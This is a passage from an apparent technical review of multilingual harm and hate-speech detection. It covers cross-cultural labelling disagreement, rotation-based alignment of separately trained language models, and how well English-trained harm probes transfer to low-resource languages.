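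Similarity between languages can't explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other, because it is the same in both directions. With Gemma-4, transfer from Arabic to Indonesian scored 81, while transfer from Indonesian to Arabic scored 53. Both datasets come from Twitter and have about 4,500 hateful training posts, so differences in the posts' content or labelling are a more likely cause.

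Each language has its own dataset, so language and labelling change together in nearly every cell of the table. The Urdu definition of hate includes profanity and vulgar insults, while the Turkish one requires an attack, a threat or incitement against someone because of an identifying trait. Even with perfect translation, a merely vulgar post would count as hateful under the Urdu definition and harmless under the Turkish one. English and French have the same listed definition, word for word, and their posts come from the same years and from collections by the same researchers. The score of 78 for English to French therefore can't be attributed solely to the similarity between the two languages.

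Results from pooling data across languages also hint at conflicting labels. Bokaei and colleagues trained one LLaMA-3 model on 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts from each language. It had almost exactly as much Persian data as the Persian-only model, but scored 67 on Persian, down from 80. Pooling Persian with only Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian raised the Persian score to 83.

The researchers hypothesise that shared culture explains some of the remaining pattern, but they did not measure its effect. They read posts that a classifier caught only after training on another language, and found that explicit abuse transferred even between distant languages. A Persian-trained classifier recognised a French death wish containing a racial slur. Hatred that relies on history or sarcasm transferred less easily. A Spanish-trained classifier missed a Chinese post that attacked women through a story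 about a Tang emperor, but a Korean-trained one caught it.

### The same posts in five countries

An experiment in a single language gives better evidence about culture. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 English posts using the same definition. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority label became that country's label.

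The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia's and Britain's labels matched most often (83.7%), and Singapore's and South Africa's least often (74.0%). A classifier that reproduced Singapore's labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on about 26% of these posts when judged by South Africa's labels.

Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between individuals. But when Lee and colleagues formed random groups of five annotators, ignoring nationality, those groups agreed with each other more often than the national groups did. Agreement was lower between countries that are further apart on an index of cultural distance (correlation −0.66, from only ten pairs). The researchers had looked for posts likely to be hateful, so annotators would disagree much less often over ordinary posts.

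### Do harmful requests vary less?

Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous in any country, whereas a slur hurts because a community recognises it as a slur. It seems plausible that people would agree more about harmful requests than about insults, and that labels for requests would transfer better between languages.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* similarly argues that harmful acts such as demanding money or isolating a child exist in every language, even though the wording differs. Two of its three authors work for a company that sells safety software. The paper calls its claim a hypothesis and says that the datasets needed to test it do not exist. It also gives the example of "Don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present. No text classifier could distinguish these cases using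 the message alone.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, come closest to measuring how many harmful requests are harmful in every culture. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and mark each as harmful everywhere ("global") or only in some cultures ("local"). The speakers marked 66% of the prompts as global overall, from 51% in Filipino to 81% in Arabic.

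These percentages are weak evidence about weapons. The instructions gave "How to build a bomb?" as an example of universal harm and a question about consuming marijuana as an example of local harm, so the annotators did not reach those judgements independently. None of the nine harm categories covers weapons. The writers also chose what to write about, and each judged the prompt from a single country. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about the same 66 types of harmful content. The types considered most severe varied significantly by country, but the survey was about Facebook posts, not requests to an AI system.

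*Pak3H* (2026) reports that a harm classifier gave consistent judgements on English and Urdu answers for concrete harms, such as privacy violations and explicit content. The paper attributes the weaker safety of the Urdu answers to cultural sensitivities and regional harms, including sectarian ones. It does not report a similar check on those regional harms, where an English-trained classifier seems most likely to fail.

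*CultureGuard* (2025) found that classifiers did not generally do worse on culturally specific prompts. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 71.8 over nine languages on the full set of prompts and 81.2 on the cultural subset, though the difference may only reflect a larger share of harmful prompts in the subset. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that language models' internal representations of culturally adapted prompts are also close to those of literal translations in the same language.

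No study seems to have given people in several countries the same translated requests about weapons, drugs and fraud and compared their labels, as Lee and colleagues did with hateful posts. Such a study would need only a few hundred prompts and a handful of annotators per country.

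## Rotating the hidden states of language models

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so no linear classifier that uses such averages can sort "kill him", "let him live" and their negations correctly. A language model can supply a better vector. It splits a text into tokens (words and word fragments), gives each token a starting vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. In models that generate text, only earlier tokens affect this update, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

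A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes hidden states as input. Its score is still w · x + b, but x now depends on how the words combine, so adding "do not" can make one sentence more harmful and another less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where words like "kill" are a poor guide to harm because they also appear in safe prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier.

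The coordinates of a Swahili model's hidden states are arbitrary, like those of Swahili word vectors, so an English probe can score them only after they are mapped into the English model's space. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found that a rotation can provide this mapping for other tasks. They trained separate BERT models in five languages and used Procrustes to fit rotations to words matched across 10,000 translated sentences. They then trained extra layers on top of the English model to find names or analyse grammar, and ran those layers on the rotated hidden states of the other models. This worked fairly well, best in the middle layers, though usually not as well as a model trained on both languages together. Performance dropped more for finding names than for analysing grammar.

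### Comparing models that share nothing

The most thorough study of such rotations is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026). It uses the Goldfish models, which cover 350 languages and are each trained on only one (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, *Goldfish*, 2024). The models share a design but no parameters, and each has its own training text and its own vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

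The main tests cover nine languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese), which form 36 pairs. Each model was trained on 1000 MB of text. To get one vector per sentence, Zhou and colleagues usually averaged the hidden states, giving later tokens more weight. In a four-token sentence, the weights would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

They first measured how similar the spaces are, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

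1. Give n sentences to one model and their translations to the other, and centre each model's sentence vectors on zero.
2. Within each model, compute the dot product of every two sentence vectors. This gives two n × n tables, K and L.
3. Compare the tables: CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional. Rotating either space doesn't change its dot products, so we can use CKA to measure similarity without finding the rotation.

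Suppose that each hidden state is a single number, and that three sentences have the values 1, 0 and −1 in one model and 2, 0 and −2 in the other. L is then four times K, and CKA is 1. Shuffling the second model's sentences so that the values become 0, 2 and −2 lowers CKA to 4/16 = 0.25. The score stays above zero because shuffling keeps each sentence's dot product with itself on the diagonal of the table, where it still lines up with other such products. A CKA score therefore means little without the score for shuffled sentences to compare it with.

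Across the 36 pairs, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones. The paper's pair-by-pair figures are slightly higher, at about 0.80 and 0.24. The result also held in a less controlled comparison, with averages of 0.71 and 0.18. That comparison used five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which different research groups built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian.

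Languages with similar grammar had more similar spaces. CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with syntactic distance, compared with −0.44 for geographic distance and −0.37 for distance on the language family tree. These distances are correlated with one another, so the ranking doesn't show that grammar is the cause.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the CKA test, but no other test, with English and four languages that they call low-resource. These are the scores in the middle layer:

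| Paired with English | True translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Northern Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The first three languages have similar scores to Chinese, which scored 0.82 and 0.23 with English in the last layer. The gap between the two scores is smaller for Amharic because its shuffled score is high.

Some of the similarity could come from English text in the other languages' training data. Language-identification software labelled at most 0.1% of the sampled lines as English in the other eight main languages. Zhou and colleagues reasonably dismiss this as about 1 MB of text, less than even the smallest Goldfish models were trained on. But the same argument doesn't work for Swahili, where the software labelled 1.5% of lines as English, or roughly 15 MB.

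Researchers disagree about why separately trained models should end up with similar spaces. Zhou and colleagues relate their results to the "Platonic" hypothesis that models converge on a shared representation of reality. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) think that conclusion is unjustified even if the spaces do match.

### Finding translations with a rotation

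A high CKA suggests that a good map exists but doesn't supply one. For each of the 36 pairs, Zhou and colleagues therefore collected about 5,000 translated sentences, fitted maps to 80% of them and tested the maps on the rest. They compared a Procrustes rotation with an affine map (any matrix plus a shift) and a small neural network. The score is the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour after mapping was the correct translation:

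| Map, last layer | Candidates from the test set only | Candidates from all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% |

The rotation performed better even though its average error was larger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the looser maps reduce the error by stretching some directions more than others, which distorts the angles that the search relies on. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) likewise found that a rotation matched or beat a looser linear map in 49 of 56 comparisons between language models, though only after transforming the vectors.

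The middle layers did better still. Even with all the sentences as candidates, the best layer matched English sentences to the right translation 98% of the time for French, 99% for Russian, 98% for Chinese and 92% for Arabic. The word-vector map that Smith and colleagues fitted to sentences had 68% accuracy, though with a much larger pool of 200,000 candidates.

Despite these scores, the remaining error in layer 8 was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors for the same four languages. Zhou and colleagues argue that most of this error does no damage, because about 70% of it (measured by squared length) lies outside the 50 directions in which the target sentences vary most.

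That argument may not hold for a harm probe. Harmful and harmless prompts about the same subject may differ in a direction that accounts for little of the overall variation among sentences. The best probes also tend to favour such directions. Sadeghi and Becker compute theirs as

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and λ limits the correction. Multiplying by the inverse gives extra weight to directions with little spread, which are probably the ones that the rotation matches worst. A larger λ would make the probe rely less on them, at some cost in English accuracy. Still, their own probes kept most of their performance after transfer through maps that left over half of the variance unexplained, so a large average error need not ruin a probe.

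### Moving a fact from one model to another

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a rotated hidden state has the right effect inside the other model, a technique known as activation patching:

1. Give the English model "The capital of France is" and save the hidden states of "France".
2. Give the German model the same sentence about another country, such as Spain.
3. Replace the German model's hidden states for "Spanien" with the rotated ones for "France", from an early layer up to the last.
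4. Check whether the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than before.

With 30 countries, there are 870 such combinations. The probability rose in 66% to 85% of them across the five target languages (French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese), with German at 85%. Using the target model's own hidden states for France raised it in 76% to 98%, which is the most that any map could be expected to achieve. Random vectors raised it in about 50%, and unrotated English hidden states raised it in fewer.

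The test counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", even if "Madrid" remains the more likely answer, although the paper describes this as flipping the model's prediction. Zhou and colleagues also picked the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German figure was 80%.

The same English–German rotations worked to some extent for six other kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in. Rotated hidden states beat random vectors in every case, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one, the composers of musical works. This is encouraging for a harm filter because the rotations were computed from averages over ordinary sentences but still worked on single words in a different task, and a harm probe would need similar generality.

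### How much text the models need

Chang and colleagues trained Goldfish models on up to four standard dataset sizes per language. They adjusted the sizes because some languages take more bytes to express the same content. Khmer, for example, takes nearly four times as many as English.

| Training text | Languages with enough text | Equivalent in English tokens | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
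| 5 MB | 350 | 1 million | 39 million |
| 10 MB | 288 | 2 million | 39 million |
| 100 MB | 166 | 20 million | 125 million |
| 1000 MB | 83 | 200 million | 125 million |

Swahili, Amharic, Tagalog and Uzbek are all in the top group, which contains fewer than a quarter of the 350 languages. By this standard they don't lack text, though they may lack harm labels. The Amharic Wikipedia has roughly 1.3 million words, which would only be enough for one of the smallest models. Chang and colleagues reached 1000 MB by adding web crawls and other collections. They note that many of the world's languages have less than 5 MB of publicly available text.

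CKA rose at every step from 5 MB to 1000 MB of text. The step from 10 to 100 MB also brings a larger model, but the other two steps don't, so more text seems to help by itself. Zhou and colleagues ran the retrieval and patching tests only on the 1000 MB models, so it is unknown how quickly the rotation gets worse with less text, or whether it works at all for the 267 languages with less than 1000 MB.

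They acknowledge that their nine languages are mostly well-resourced and Indo-European, and that parallel sentences take effort to obtain in small languages. They didn't try to find the rotation without sentence pairs, although vec2vec aligns text encoders without them. They suggest, among other things, training a model for a low-resource language from the start so that its space matches an English one, much as IsoVec does with word vectors.

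Another difficulty is that Goldfish models are weak. Chang and colleagues found that the models predicted text better than four much larger multilingual models, released between 2022 and 2024, in 98 of 204 languages. But they averaged only 28% on reading comprehension, where guessing would score 25%, and did little better than chance on two tests of common sense. Such a model may have learned which words tend to appear with "poison" without learning to distinguish a question about how a poison works from a request for help using it.

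### Rotations inside a multilingual model

Rotations can also help within a single model that was trained on all its languages together. Ahmad and colleagues asked eight such models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to judge 1,500 claims as true or false in English and seven other languages. The models' answers had an average AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. Probes trained separately in each language scored higher, at 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the others. The models' answers therefore did not fully reflect the information in their hidden states about whether a claim was true.

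Their method, RoSh, applies the formula for centred word vectors, R(y − ȳ) + x̄, to the hidden state y just before the model answers, with x̄ and ȳ now the averages of hidden states. RoSh does this in up to three layers. Ahmad and colleagues fitted R to 750 claims and their translations, then tested it on the other 750. On average, RoSh closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages. The biggest gain was in Arabic with the smallest model, whose score rose from 0.523, close to guessing, to 0.841. Several of the larger models had only a small gap to begin with.

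They also ran a set of comparisons to see which parts of the method mattered. These are average scores for the seven languages:

| Change to the hidden states | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift and rotation (RoSh) | 0.853 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Shift and rotation, fitted to wrongly paired claims | 0.621 |

The unconstrained map did worse than leaving the hidden states unchanged. It was fitted to only 750 pairs of hidden states with 3,072 to 8,192 dimensions, so it could match those pairs closely and still distort other hidden states. Zhou and colleagues had about 4,000 pairs for 768 dimensions, which probably explains why their affine map was only moderately worse than the rotation.

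When a rotation is fitted to fewer pairs than there are dimensions, part of it is arbitrary too, but here this hardly mattered. When Ahmad and colleagues switched to another equally good rotation in two of the models, AUROC changed by less than 0.001. The 750 pairs covered nearly all the directions in which the test claims varied. But the claims were unusually uniform, since 1,098 of the 1,500 came from three templates, about twin cities, shared borders and official languages. Prompts to an AI system vary much more, so the arbitrary part of a rotation fitted to 750 of them would matter more.

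RoSh's rotation requires no labels, but Ahmad and colleagues chose the layers by checking which ones most improved the scores on labelled claims. Such labels are easy to get for facts, because a claim that is true in English is also true in Turkish, but harm labels carry over less reliably.

None of the seven languages (Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish) is low-resource. Rotation also doesn't always help a jointly trained model. In *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations* (2020), rotating the hidden states of multilingual BERT barely changed its accuracy on natural language inference. Average accuracy across six languages was 72.4% without rotation, 72.7% with rotations fitted to sentences, and 72.2% with rotations fitted to words.

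### The untested step

No published study seems to have trained a harm probe on an English model and applied it, through a rotation, to a separately trained model in another language. The score for a Swahili prompt with hidden state y would be

s = w · (R(y − ȳ) + x̄) + b

Researchers have tested the parts of this method separately. Rotations can match sentences across separately trained models, and probes for concepts other than harm can transfer between models that work in the same language. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, probe transfer worked even from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, about the size of Goldfish.

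The rotation may not need to be very precise. Tsatsos applied harm probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to reasoning and chat models built from those base models. The direction that best separated unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. Each derived model had started from its base model's weights, though, so this was a much easier test than moving a probe from English to Swahili.

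A small experiment could test the missing step:

1. **Choose the models.** Use the English Goldfish model trained on 1000 MB, the Swahili and Amharic ones, and models for several languages with less text. German serves as an easy case. All should be 12-layer models, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, because those trained on 5 or 10 MB have only 512 and a square rotation would not fit. For languages with less than 100 MB, Chang and colleagues provide 12-layer models trained on all the available text. Running Swahili with both the 100 MB and the 1000 MB model would show the effect of text alone.
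2. **Train the English probe.** The harmless examples should include hard negatives, which are harmless texts written to look like harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) gives a suitable procedure for multilingual models, which selects the layer by cross-validated AUROC in English and so needs no labels in the other language.
3. **Fit the rotation.** FLORES, a collection of about 2,000 sentences translated into some 200 languages, is a good source of neutral pairs because Chang and colleagues kept it out of the training text. A second rotation fitted to Bible verses would show what happens when nothing better exists.
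4. **Write the test prompts.** Each language needs about 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, including hard negatives. Native speakers should write half of them from scratch and translate the other half from English, and at least two people should label each prompt. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* similarly tests literal translations and culturally adapted prompts separately. With 300 of each kind, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.035.
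5. **Run the comparisons.** The rotated probe should beat the same probe without a rotation, with a rotation fitted to shuffled sentences, and with averaged word vectors in place of hidden states. A probe trained on Swahili labels shows how well any linear probe could do with the Swahili model. The rotated probe's result can be given as a share of that probe's above-chance AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker do.
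6. **Test the threshold.** Set it to give 1% false alarms in English, then measure recall and false alarms in Swahili. Since 1% of 300 prompts is only three, this also requires several thousand ordinary Swahili texts, nearly all of which will be harmless.

Different failures would point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The English probe fails on English hard negatives | The English model is too weak |
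| The probe trained on Swahili labels also fails | The Swahili model is too weak |
| That probe works, but the rotated English one fails | The rotation misplaces the harm direction |
| The rotated probe works only on translated prompts | Swahili speakers express or judge harm differently |
| AUROC is high, but there are too many false alarms | The threshold doesn't carry over |

Goldfish models are small enough to run on a laptop, so most of the cost would be paying native speakers. The first two failures seem the most likely, because these models do poorly on reading comprehension. A weak English model is easy to replace with a larger one, because Procrustes can also map 768 numbers into a larger space, such as the 2,048 dimensions of a billion-parameter model, and R = UVᵀ still preserves every distance. A weak Swahili model is harder to improve, because a larger model trained on the same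 small amount of text would probably be no better.

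## English-trained harm probes inside multilingual models

Most chat models learn many languages in one shared space, so a developer can train a probe on English prompts and apply it directly to Swahili ones. This is equivalent to setting R = I, and it works only if harm lies in roughly the same direction in both languages. Joint training makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and RoSh's gains for true and false claims show that languages inside one model can be misaligned.

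In 2026, three groups tested harm probes on low-resource languages and came to apparently incompatible conclusions.

### Fitting a probe

The simplest harm probe needs only two averages. The developer runs labelled prompts through the model, saves a hidden state h for each one, and averages the harmful prompts (μ_H) and the harmless ones (μ_N) separately. The probe's direction and score are

w = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖ and s = w · h

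Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, and that the average is μ_H = (5, 1) for harmful prompts and μ_N = (1, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.8, −0.6). The average harmful prompt then scores 3.4 and the average harmless one −1.6, so a threshold halfway between them is 0.9. A new prompt at (4, 2) scores 2.0, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it.

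The developer also has to choose a layer and a way to combine the hidden states of many tokens into one vector. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts in twelve small models. The mean-difference probe had an average AUROC of 0.975, and a version that optimised the ranking directly had 0.982. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first caught 71% of harmful prompts and the second caught 80%, a much larger difference than in AUROC.

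The harm direction computed from the last token's hidden state was about 73 degrees away from the one computed from the largest value of each coordinate over the whole prompt. Despite this angle, each direction detected harm in vectors from the other method with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99.

### Choosing the layer where languages agree

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, choose the layer by how closely it matches translations. For English sentences eᵢ and their translations lᵢ, they compute

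U = mean cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − mean cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j in the second term

U subtracts the similarity between unrelated sentences because in some layers all sentences have similar representations. A layer where translations have a cosine similarity of 0.90 and unrelated sentences 0.85 has a U of only 0.05, while one with similarities of 0.70 and 0.20 has a U of 0.50. Computing U requires translated sentences but no harm labels.

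In Llama 3.3 70B, U was highest at layer 57 of 81. A harm classifier that used this layer was right 73.4% of the time on four toxicity datasets, compared with 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. The classifier is a small neural network whose input is the average of the prompt's hidden states. Because the chat model computes those states anyway, running the classifier adds almost no time.

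OmniGuard's accuracy averaged 86.22% over 53 natural languages, with a surprisingly small difference between high-resource languages (88.3%) and low-resource ones (85.6%). But OmniGuard was not trained only on English. Verma and colleagues machine-translated 2,800 English prompts, and the training set covered 29 of the 53 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Maori. Amharic, Zulu and Sinhala were among the 24 languages used only for testing.

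The accuracy figures also mostly measure recall. Many of the benchmarks seem to contain only harmful prompts, since a comparison classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to zero on them. A filter that flagged everything would score 100% on such benchmarks. OmniGuard scored 87% to 90% on the translated ones, but only 75% to 77% on the two translated benchmarks that also contained harmless texts. PolyGuard, one of the guard models compared earlier, did slightly better on those two.

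### A harm direction across 23 languages

When a chat model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. A probe can help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

Aziz and colleagues used a harm probe to explain why their three chat models refused harmful prompts only half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The harmful prompts came largely from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful English instructions, and two similar sets, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used Google Translate to produce most of the prompts. They computed a mean-difference direction from the last token's hidden state, pooling ten high-resource languages, so this probe was also trained on more than English.

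The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in all 23 languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most of them and far above 0.5 even in the weakest. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, so a threshold set on high-resource languages could miss them.

Suppose a probe's scores average 10 for harmful prompts in English and 4 in Khmer, harmless prompts average 0 in both languages, and the threshold is 5. The probe may rank harmful Khmer prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly and still flag hardly any of them. One typical harmful prompt and one typical harmless prompt in Khmer would be enough to suggest a threshold near 2 for that language.

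Aziz and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a few labelled prompts in the new language. One or two prompts per class often improved F1 on the test prompts. With so few labels, keeping the English direction usually worked better than computing a new one, probably because a direction in these models requires estimating thousands of numbers instead of one.

They also built a classifier from ten harm directions, one for each high-resource language. With 32 labelled prompts per class in the new language, it flagged many of the harmful prompts that the chat models failed to refuse:

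| Model | Refused, high-resource | Refused, low-resource | Flagged by the probe, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 67.9% |

The last column shows only recall, so it needs to be read alongside F1. Averaged over budgets of 0 to 64 labelled prompts per class, the classifier's F1 was 0.895 for Gemma, 0.815 for Qwen and 0.720 for Llama. Each test set had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.696. The Llama classifier was barely above that, and with a single direction it was slightly below, at 0.680.

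Labels from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. With Gemma, F1 averaged 0.912 when the labels and test prompts were in the same language and 0.908 when they were in different languages. The drop was larger with Qwen, from 0.843 to 0.792, and with Llama, from 0.804 to 0.628, which is below the score from flagging every prompt. Using labels from a neighbouring language may therefore work, but a developer would need labels in the target language to check.

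The researchers tried two more sets of harmful prompts, MultiJail and IndoSafety, which native speakers had translated, edited or written. The best Gemma classifiers reached 93% accuracy on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, but the harmless prompts were still translated Alpaca instructions. Errors on IndoSafety were most common for prompts about leaks of private data, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, which are less obviously harmful in their wording than requests about weapons.

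### Easy and hard negatives

A probe can separate two sets of prompts by learning any difference between them. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop while Alpaca instructions usually don't, so punctuation alone nearly separates the two, and he removed the final punctuation. Neither of the two multilingual studies that pair these datasets mentions removing it, and translation usually keeps the full stop.

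Researchers call harmless prompts from an unrelated source easy negatives. Hard negatives share a topic with a harmful prompt, as a request to analyse malware does with a request to deploy it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) trained probes in five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on 70 matched English pairs. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on an easier test to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners, even without a change of language.

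Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that easy negatives explain the good results in low-resource languages. They trained logistic-regression probes on English prompts only, chose the layer by cross-validation in English, and tested the probes on machine translations into nine languages. The easy test paired AdvBench with Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest, in which harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. These are some of the AUROCs:

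| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

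Transfer was nearly perfect in Qwen with easy negatives. With hard negatives, it remained good in French, Arabic and Hindi but dropped sharply in the three low-resource languages. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic in Qwen is 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance.

Balani and Panda seem to misdescribe their data. They call the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but Röttger and colleagues wrote those prompts as unsafe contrasts to XSTest's 250 safe prompts, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". Balani and Panda's class sizes match this division, so they probably labelled the prompts correctly and made the mistake only in the description. If they had used safe requests as the harmful class, the hard test would not measure harm detection.

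### Translation quality and tokenisation

Poor translation could also cause the drop. To check, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score based on shared short character sequences. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, but AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

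A high chrF in this control doesn't show that the harmless prompts still sounded harmless in translation. XSTest includes 25 safe prompts with ambiguous words and 25 with figures of speech, such as "kill time". If the software translates "kill time" word for word into Telugu, the result may be meaningless or sound violent, yet translating it back into English can still produce "kill time".

A language's resource level still predicted the drop when chrF was held constant, with a partial correlation of 0.695 in Qwen. The reported p-value of 0.038 matches the formula for an ordinary correlation across nine languages, but accounting for the control variable raises it to about 0.056. The same correction raises Aya's p-value from 0.032 to about 0.049, so the evidence from both models is borderline.

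Qwen used 8.2 tokens per English word of the original prompt in Telugu and 5.2 in Amharic. Splitting words into so many fragments might weaken the signal that reaches the last token, but Hindi used 5.3 and its AUROC fell by only 0.069. Controlling for both chrF and token count reduced the partial correlation for resource level to 0.280 in Qwen and 0.419 in Aya, and neither was statistically significant. Nine languages, only three of them low-resource, are too few to separate the effects of resource level, translation quality and tokenization.

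### What else changed between the tests

Balani and Panda write that the two tests differ only in how wording relates to meaning, but they replaced the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones. Changing the harmful prompts may matter a great deal, because the easier test in Schwarz's study paired AdvBench's harmful prompts with XSTest's safe ones, and AUROC was still at least 0.996. XSTest's safe prompts are apparently hard to classify only when the harmful prompts resemble them.

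Cross-validation in Qwen also selected different layers for the two tests, layer 13 for the easy one and layer 23, near the end of the model, for the hard one. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) found that safety features and language-identifying features overlap most in the late layers of Qwen and Llama, but stay largely separate in Gemma. It covered eight languages, none of them low-resource by the Common Crawl rule. Still, the best layer for English could be a poor one for Swahili, which may explain part of the drop. A sensible comparison would be OmniGuard's rule, which picks the layer where representations of translations are most similar.

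Finally, the test prompts were translations of the prompts the probe was trained on. With 450 prompts and 3,584 coordinates per hidden state, the probe could partly memorise the prompts and so score well on their translations. This should inflate the scores, so the low ones in Swahili and Amharic are, if anything, too high. But the inflation is probably greatest in languages where the model matches translations well, which would exaggerate the gap between French and Swahili.

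### How much of the English direction remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured something different. They computed the difference between average unsafe and safe prompts in English, r_en, and the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, r. The retained share is

(r_en · r) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

If r_en = (4, −3), as in the example above, and r = (2, 2), the retained share is 2/25 = 8%. The share is low mainly because the direction from the safe average to the unsafe one differs from the English direction by 82 degrees. The two averages are still 2.8 apart, compared with 5 in English.

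The harmful prompts came from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of them and then wrote localised versions. These are the retained shares at layer 16, first for the literal translations and then for the localised prompts:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
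| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

The English probes worked well in English, but only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that harm has no universal direction across these languages.

Dividing each retained share by the cosine between r_en and r gives the length of r relative to r_en, which ranges from 28% to 60% for the literal prompts. The unsafe and safe prompts were therefore a fair distance apart in every language, but mostly in directions other than the English one.

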